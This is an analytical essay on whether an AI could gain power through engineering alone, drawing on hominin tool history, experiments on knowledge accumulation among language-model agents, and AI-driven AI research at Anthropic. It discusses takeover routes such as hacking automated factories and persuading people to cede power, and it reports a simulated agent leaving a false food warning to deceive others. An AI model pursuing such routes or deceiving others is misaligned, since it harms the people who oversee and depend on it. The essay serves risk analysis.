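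Yudkowsky responded in a 2021 discussion of the essay that chimpanzees are nearly useless for such work because their minds are not general. Building a nuclear plant involves so many unfamiliar problems that natural selection could not have prepared any species, including humans, for each of them separately. The abilities that helped our ancestors chip handaxes, make water containers and outwit one another happened to be general enough, once people had added ways of thinking that required no change in the brain.

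Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how abruptly AI will improve, but both positions weaken the inference from animals to AI. If Christiano is right, a crow's limited technology does not show what a mind of similar power could do if someone had developed it for engineering. If Yudkowsky is right, crows and chimpanzees lack a general ability that an AI might have.

Yudkowsky's account has a difficulty too, because hominins made handaxes for over a million years without building much else. Perhaps their abilities became general only towards the end of that time. If they were general earlier, the added ways of thinking must have taken hundreds of thousands of years to build up, and Yudkowsky would nearly agree with Grace and Levy about what held hominins back.

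### How much accumulated knowledge explains

Dominance came after hominins began to accumulate knowledge, but with the long lag described earlier. In a passage of his 2016 book that DeLong quotes, Henrich says accumulation probably began over a million years ago, which would make the lag longer than Paige and Perreault's date implies. Neanderthals accumulated techniques too, so Bostrom's question about why they did not switch humanity off is as hard to answer with a purely cultural explanation as with one based on brain size.

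Levy makes the stronger claim that unaided human problem-solving is not very much more impressive than that of gorillas or baboons. In one experiment he cites, adults used a rake with its tines down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat edge, but children mostly copied the adults' poor technique. Levy infers that our ancestors evolved such a strong tendency to copy because copying local techniques served them better than working things out.

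That may explain why children copy, but a child who trusts an adult's method may still be able to find a better one. Most of Snyder's volunteers worked out how to make a cutting tool, while untrained chimpanzees did not. The volunteers were already familiar with knives, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but nothing in it suggests that humans and chimpanzees differ only slightly in individual ability.

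Accumulated knowledge could have been necessary for dominance without being the only thing that mattered. If it was necessary, ability alone was not enough. The third step of the argument assumes that extra ability adds little once the knowledge exists, but that does not follow.

### More ability with the same knowledge

Finding out what extra ability adds would require comparing minds that differ in ability but have the same knowledge. Grace looks for such cases within modern society. She says that geniuses live much like people of average intelligence. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people with an average IQ, and elected representatives are only slightly cleverer than average.

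People may be too alike for these comparisons to reveal much. Grace doubts this because of chess, where the best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo rating scale. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points lower would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The difference between an amateur and someone moving at random may be between 400 and 2,800 points. However, much of the gap between the best and worst players comes from study and practice, often of openings and endings that earlier players worked out. The gap therefore partly measures inherited knowledge, which the comparison needs to hold constant.

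Income is also a poor measure of what an engineer could do, because a scientist may make a valuable discovery and earn little from it. No human society has contained an engineer far more capable than the best human, so claims about one are extrapolations. Levy accepts that machines might outcompete us by a different route from ours, just as we outcompete birds without being able to fly.

### Starting from nothing

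"Engineering ability does not bring power" can mean that a lone engineer who starts from nothing gains little, that a lone engineer who starts from humanity's knowledge gains little, or that engineering cannot bring power without human cooperation. The evidence is strongest for the first claim.

No hominin is known to have invented more than a small part of a technology alone, and even well-equipped explorers failed to replace local knowledge in time to save themselves. Grace writes that human-level intelligence without culture would probably produce "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". This is deliberately extreme, since Snyder's volunteers made a cutting tool in an afternoon, but a steam engine is far harder to invent than a sharp stone.

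A much cleverer engineer would get further, though how much further is a guess. Some delays would remain however fast the engineer thought, such as finding ore, building a furnace, waiting for it to heat up, and making simple tools before better ones. The best-supported of the three claims is the least relevant to AI, however, because an AI would not start from nothing. Its developers train it on what people have already written.

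### Starting from what people have written

Grace grants that an AI may learn most of what it needs by reading the internet. Her best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. In that case, she says, people's misunderstanding of the source of human power may make little difference to the outcome.

Levy also considers an AI that has read humanity's journals, books and newspapers. He thinks that in an unchanging world, this AI would have more intellectual power than people, because it would be more intelligent and have roughly as much culture. He expects the world to keep changing, so the AI would also need new knowledge. But he sees no obstacle in principle to AIs accumulating their own culture, and suggests that they might design better ways to do so.

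Levy then bases his reassurance on a different argument. Groups reason better when their members disagree, because each person looks for faults in the others' ideas. AIs would therefore have a reason to keep people flourishing, as a source of different opinions, and people could adopt the AIs' inventions. Levy does not claim this is decisive, and he accepts that AIs might simulate the diversity they need. Even if they could not, wanting different opinions would give them a reason to keep some people thinking freely, but not to leave those people in control.

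Hominin history supports neither optimism nor alarm about an engineer with humanity's knowledge, because it contains no comparable case. How much such an engineer could gain depends largely on what remains to be invented. Grace gives the example of forks, which are already about 95 per cent as good as they can be, so even a brilliant designer could improve them only slightly. If Derex is right, the larger gains would come from using new natural phenomena, so an engineer who invented the bow while everyone else still had handaxes might gain a great deal.

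People would also have AI tools to help them. Grace notes that an independent AI system should be compared with people using the best available tools, including AI that does not pursue goals of its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, go further and argue that human ability has never had a fixed biological limit, because people keep extending it with tools. When the writer Scott Alexander objected that evolution on the savannah had not prepared people to be excellent forecasters, they replied that they had meant trained teams with computers, not unaided savannah-dwellers.

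This is a fair correction to any comparison between a future machine and a person with no equipment, but it is less reassuring if the best tools are the systems people need protection from. Grace lists some advantages an independent system might keep, such as knowing the final goal at every stage. She thinks a smoother connection between its abilities would matter most in quick exchanges and less in large, slow projects such as advanced science.

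### One engineer or a society

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years. Grace points out that it took this much labor even though the famously brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. She concludes that people who expect an AI somewhat cleverer than a person to outdo such a project are wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

If the project took three years, it used 300,000 person-years. One engineer who did the work of ten would need 30,000 years, which supports Grace's point. But 100,000 copies of an AI, each as productive as one person, would need three years, or less than four months if each did the work of ten. These figures assume that the work is all thinking and divides neatly among the copies, but much of the project's workforce built and ran large industrial plants.

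An AI system made up of many running copies may therefore be closer to a society than to an individual. Grace allows for this, writing that society-scale results probably require a "society-scale entity". She thinks AI systems with slightly more total ability than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but systems with the ability of a million modern civilisations probably could. The number of copies and their speed could matter as much as how clever each one is.

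Copies might also avoid some of the losses that slowed human accumulation. People age and die, and their successors need years to learn what they knew. If AI systems could store what they learned and share it exactly, r in the earlier calculation would be 1, and the stock would keep growing even if they never became more inventive. But identical copies might all make the same mistake, as many of Saral's participants did with the coloured flowers. Levy's point about disagreement also applies, since a hundred thousand copies that think alike may find fewer new ideas than a hundred thousand different people.

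Some achievements depend less on how many people work on them. Grace suggests grading mathematical problems by difficulty. If several people can solve level 9 problems but nobody can solve level 10 problems, adding more people of the same ability may not help. The first AI to solve a level 10 problem would be only slightly better than the best person, but it would surpass all of humanity on that measure. Whether a lone engineer can outdo a society depends on whether the obstacle is the amount of work or one idea that nobody has had.

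### What reading does not provide

Even a complete library leaves out some of what people know. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is true from knowing how to do it, and disagree about whether know-how always reduces to facts. Levy believes it does not. If he is right, an AI could read everything people have written and still lack part of their culture, and it might need a body to practise with.

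In knapping, trainees can understand the task before they have the control to carry it out. A reader can learn from a written account where to strike to thin a handaxe, but reading does not develop the motor control needed to do it.

Missing steps are a simpler problem. According to Levy, Burke and Wills missed the step of roasting nardoo before grinding it. An engineer working from documents could fail in the same way if the writers omitted a step because everyone in their trade already knew it.

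Grace observes that a factory's owner benefits from the thinking of the people who built it, even if nobody wrote that thinking down. The owner may not know, for example, why a machine runs at a particular speed. She expects AI systems to be able to use such knowledge if people give them the same opportunities as human workers. Without those opportunities, an AI would have to rediscover it by experiment, which takes equipment and time.

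These gaps make it harder to turn knowledge into working technology, but they can be overcome. People in a new industry start without inherited know-how and acquire it by trying things. An AI with robots and a workshop could do the same, and its copies could share the results. The handaxe record gives no basis for estimating how long this would take.

### Engineering without human cooperation

An AI that designs a machine still needs metal, electricity and labour to build it. However good its design, an AI without hands would be in the position of Ferar's volunteers, who needed an expert to strike every blow. If it persuaded or paid people to build the machine, it would no longer be relying on engineering alone.

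Grace also notes that a person's power depends heavily on whether others employ, pay and listen to them. An AI that cannot legally own property or sign a contract will have difficulty buying a factory. She expects companies to sell most of what AI systems produce and keep the proceeds, so the systems would not grow rich from their own work. Households today do not build private stocks of technology that rival the world's, and she sees no reason to expect a moderately superhuman AI to do so.

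Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so the AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI will take decades to transform the economy because so many things have to go right first. Much of this argument concerns how quickly organisations adopt a technology. A system trying to seize control would not have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise, but it would still need energy, materials and working machines.

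Engineering might still bring an AI power without cooperation. The law restrains an AI only if someone can enforce it, and people who fear a takeover are thinking of a system that would ignore the law. Such a system might break into the software that controls an automated factory, which would count as engineering because it requires nobody's agreement. This would be of limited use while people still had to deliver the materials and repair the machines, but the system would need people less as other machines did more of that work.

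Some technologies might also need very little industry. Living cells build complicated structures from common materials without a factory. An AI that could design something comparable might need only a small laboratory to make the first one. Nobody has demonstrated such a technology, and we cannot infer from the history of stone tools whether it is possible.

Early humans did not need mammoths' help to make spears, so they could take over the mammoths' land without it. An AI, by contrast, would start out depending on an economy that people built and still run. That dependence is a better reason to doubt the engineering-only route than any evidence from crows or handaxes, but it would hold an AI back only while the AI needed people and they chose not to help. Grace herself describes a future in which AI systems have no property or votes but speak so persuasively that people might willingly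 give them power.

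## Whether AI systems keep and build on what they learn

An AI that could build up its own know-how might need people less. Animals and early hominins seem to have had trouble with at least one part of building up know-how. A discovery could disappear with its inventor or group, learners may have copied difficult techniques poorly, and there were rarely many discoveries in one place to combine. AI systems avoid some of these problems because they can copy files exactly and start with much of what people have written. They have other problems, which researchers have recently begun to measure.

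### Where an AI system's knowledge is

Most of these systems are language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights are stored in a computer file, so a developer can copy them exactly, and each copy needs no practice to do what the original can.

Developers normally leave an AI model's weights unchanged once training ends. If one copy of the model later works out how to repair a faulty program, copying its weights does not pass on the solution, which exists only in the current session until someone or something saves it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, points out that whatever such models accumulate has to build up outside them, for example in texts.

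| Where the knowledge is | How another copy gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A developer copies the file | They contain nothing the model learned after training |
| The current session | It can't, unless something saves the session | The knowledge disappears when the session ends |
| A short note | It reads the note | The writer may leave out what matters |
| The full record of earlier sessions | It reads the record | The record can grow too long to read |
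| Saved programs and data | It runs or reads them | Mistakes remain until someone finds them |
| Training material for the next model | A developer trains a model on it | Training is expensive, and mistakes go in too |

Models learn the discoveries of many trades and sciences from their training text, but little of the physical know-how discussed earlier. The experiments below all took place on computers, so none shows whether AI systems can accumulate skill with materials.

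### Handing over to the next agent

An agent here is a language model that acts, sees the result and acts again. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much an agent's successor learns from a short note. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, two of which indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has first made one further move.

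Nobody tells the agent any of this, or what the goal is. In each attempt, or "life", it scores from 0 to 5 marks for how far it gets. The starting position changes each life, so the agent benefits from remembering rules rather than routes. All the rules fit in a 300-character note, and when Liu gave agents such a note, every model averaged at least 4.6 marks.

Liu then ran chains of eight agents. Each played one life and left its successor a note of up to 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight lives and remembered everything.

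All six models learned along the chain, and on average their scores were still rising in the eighth generation. But the chains learned more slowly than the lone agents, taking eight generations to reach the level a lone agent reached after two and a half to four lives. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 marks over the last four lives of its chains, compared with 4.41 for the lone agent and 1.96 for agents with no prior knowledge. The chains missed between 19 and 48 per cent of the lone agent's gain from experience, depending on the model.

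Knowledge therefore accumulated in the notes, since later agents did far better than agents starting afresh. But the chain did no better than one individual given the same number of attempts, and the same was true of the chains of paper-plane makers. This is a demanding comparison, because the lone agent kept everything it had seen over eight lives.

To find out where the knowledge was lost, Liu changed what the agents passed on. The table shows GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores over the last four lives in the ten worlds where its chains had lost the most.

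| What each new agent received | Average marks |
|---|---|
| A short note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| An equally short note based on the full record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent played all eight lives | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent did no harm as long as its successor could read the full record. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. Some rules become clear only after several lives, but each writer in the ordinary chain had seen just one life and a note. Writers left out observations they could not interpret, so the next agent could not combine them with its own. GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost almost nothing in worlds that the lone agent solved within two lives.

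Liu chose the ten worlds for their large losses, so they make the problem look worse than it is. Across all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's chains lost 0.64 marks, and access to the full record when writing notes recovered 0.39 of them. Stronger models handled the easier worlds well but still lost knowledge in harder ones that weaker models could hardly learn at all.

GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had 30 per cent of the rules right after the first life and 50 per cent by the fifth, then stopped improving even though scores kept rising. A correct rule was still correct in the next note 89 per cent of the time, and a missing rule appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. If those rates were constant, gains and losses would balance when the notes contained about 56 per cent of the rules, close to the 50 per cent observed. The populations in the earlier retention calculation levelled off for the same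 reason.

Telling agents to write better notes helped little. Longer notes helped more, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's score in the ten worlds to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, but going to 3,000 brought no further gain. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) also finds, using a mathematical model of learning over generations, that what a population learns depends smoothly, but not proportionally, on how much its members can communicate. If that is right, accumulation need not begin at a sharp threshold of communication.

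An AI system can largely avoid this loss by keeping complete records, which no Acheulean toolmaker could do. Liu's worlds were small enough for an agent to read the record of every earlier life, but a long engineering project would produce far more text than a model can read at once, so the model would still have to summarise the records or select which to read.

### When copies contain mistakes

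Faithful copying preserves errors as well as discoveries. When GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule wrongly in one note, it repeated the mistake in the next note 60 per cent of the time and corrected it 16 per cent. These mistakes did limited damage because only about 6 per cent of the rules in the later notes were wrong.

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, found a much larger effect when models learned from each other's answers. Four small models from different developers repeated these steps:

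1. Each model tried to solve newly generated problems by itself.
2. The other models checked each solution, and the system discarded it unless all of them accepted it.
3. The models ranked the accepted solutions by qualities such as clarity, and the best went into a shared store.
4. Once 1,024 accepted solutions had accumulated, the models trained on them, which changed their weights.

Accuracy rose over repeated rounds, then levelled off. On four sets of test questions, mostly in mathematics, the models gained between 8.8 and 18.9 percentage points on average. Their final scores were 2.9 to 6.5 points higher than the best results from methods in which a model improved without the others. The models in Zhuang's experiment therefore surpassed what they achieved alone, unlike those in Liu's chains.

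The gains depended on having other models check the solutions. The four models averaged about 41 per cent before the process and 55 per cent after it. When Zhuang removed the check, they ended at 38 per cent, below where they started. They still stored solutions and trained on them, but too many of the solutions were probably wrong. Removing the shared store had a much smaller effect, leaving them at 50 per cent.

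This is one experiment with small models, in a subject where answers are clearly right or wrong. Models can check a sum far more easily than they can tell whether a new alloy will crack after ten years. Zhuang also found that mixed groups of models improved faster and further than groups of similar ones, and suggests that different models are less likely to make the same mistakes. This fits the earlier concern that identical copies might share their errors.

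### Building on other agents' work

*TerraLingua* gives agents more freedom to combine their discoveries. Its simulations began with 20 agents on a grid who had to find food to survive. They could talk, reproduce and leave texts for others to read. No agent lived longer than 100 time steps, so only the texts could preserve agents' knowledge for later generations. In the main version, populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps, more than 16 times the maximum lifespan.

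Some texts built on earlier ones. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed plan that drew on other agents' maps of food. But a separate AI model scored the texts for novelty and found nothing new in most of them. Only about 0.4 per cent of those in the main version received a medium or high score.

A text could score highly without being useful. One that scored 4.2 out of 5 consisted of an agent's dying words. Another agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep others away.

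The experiment did not directly measure whether later agents became better at anything. In one version, agents could write texts but not read existing ones. These populations cooperated less but lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps. The researchers suggest that having less to read made the agents' task easier. Shared texts clearly affected how the agents organised themselves, but there is no sign that a growing library helped their populations survive. The agents ran on a fairly small model with very little memory, so agents running on stronger models might make better use of one another's texts.

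AI agents can at least learn things from each other that they could not create themselves. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports that groups of agents invented new languages and that new agents could learn some of them, even when those agents could not construct such a language alone. Similarly, the Chimfunshi chimpanzees learned to open a box that none of them had solved on their own. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which is a weaker claim than saying they already accumulate it.

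### How much AI contributes to AI research

AI companies can also use what their systems discover to build better ones. If each improved model speeds up work on the next, knowledge could compound, as human technology may have.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but was fully autonomous in none of it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter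 of work*.

Anthropic rated its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The index also measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the work goes. If the 26 per cent had once taken 26 per cent of the time and now took none, and everything else went at the old speed, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with much of the rest, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking the results. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

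Estimates of how much AI speeds up work come mostly from asking staff. Technical workers in one survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of roughly 4 for one of its models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, is sceptical of such numbers. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses a risk report by Anthropic, cites earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from similar surveys. But METR also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. Because of that possibility, Claude's lack of full autonomy is only limited reassurance.

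Outsiders can do little to check these figures. *When AI Builds AI*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

### Open-ended research

AI systems have become good at repeating research that people have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. Reproducing a result makes it possible to build on it, but original research also requires deciding what to try next.

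Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further computing for experiments. The agents could search the web but could not find the answers there. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a major conference.

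The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers received clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the original authors, then abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. Other AI systems reviewed their drafts dozens of times and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

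Checking helped less here than in Zhuang's experiment, because a rejected solution to a maths problem can be discarded, while criticism of a research project helps only if the agent can think of a better approach. In this respect, the agents were better at preserving and applying existing knowledge than at adding to it.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approaches. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, helped lead the study, but the original papers' authors gave the agents their low scores. Developers have since released stronger models, which Kirgis's team had not yet tested.

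### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Even a large contribution from AI might not make progress accelerate by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if companies added no more staff or computing power. Their rough calculation has three steps:

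1. Developers need about a third as much computing each year to train a model to a given standard. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year. The team infers that a 1 per cent increase in effort eventually brings about a 1 per cent increase in efficiency.
2. Raising a model's score by one point on Epoch AI's index of capabilities takes about 15 per cent more efficiency.
3. Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Otherwise, the improved model contributes too little to keep the rate of progress rising.

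Cunningham and colleagues estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that each point has recently added about 9 per cent. They think this figure has been rising, but it is below the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. Below that threshold, progress would continue, but its growth rate would fall if staff and computing power stayed fixed.

This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. Using the tenfold figure and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. If research effort has grown faster than the team assumed, the threshold would be above 15 per cent. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues ask AI companies to publish the data needed to narrow these ranges.

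Acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. AI systems might also get much better at reducing the cost of training without improving equally at other work. They would not necessarily get better at designing factories or weapons, which an engineering-only route to power would require.

AI research also needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. Cunningham's team cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on work other than the final training of its models. Researchers may therefore have to wait for chips before they can test a better idea. Companies can buy more chips as better models bring in revenue and investment, so the feedback from better models to further research depends partly on customers and investors.

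This accumulation currently takes place inside organisations that people own. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its internal platform, where an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. The agents cannot train a successor without chips, electricity and access to the stored results, all of which the company can withhold. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accepts that shortages of chips or energy could slow the trend, but considers this unlikely because it has seen no slowdown so far.
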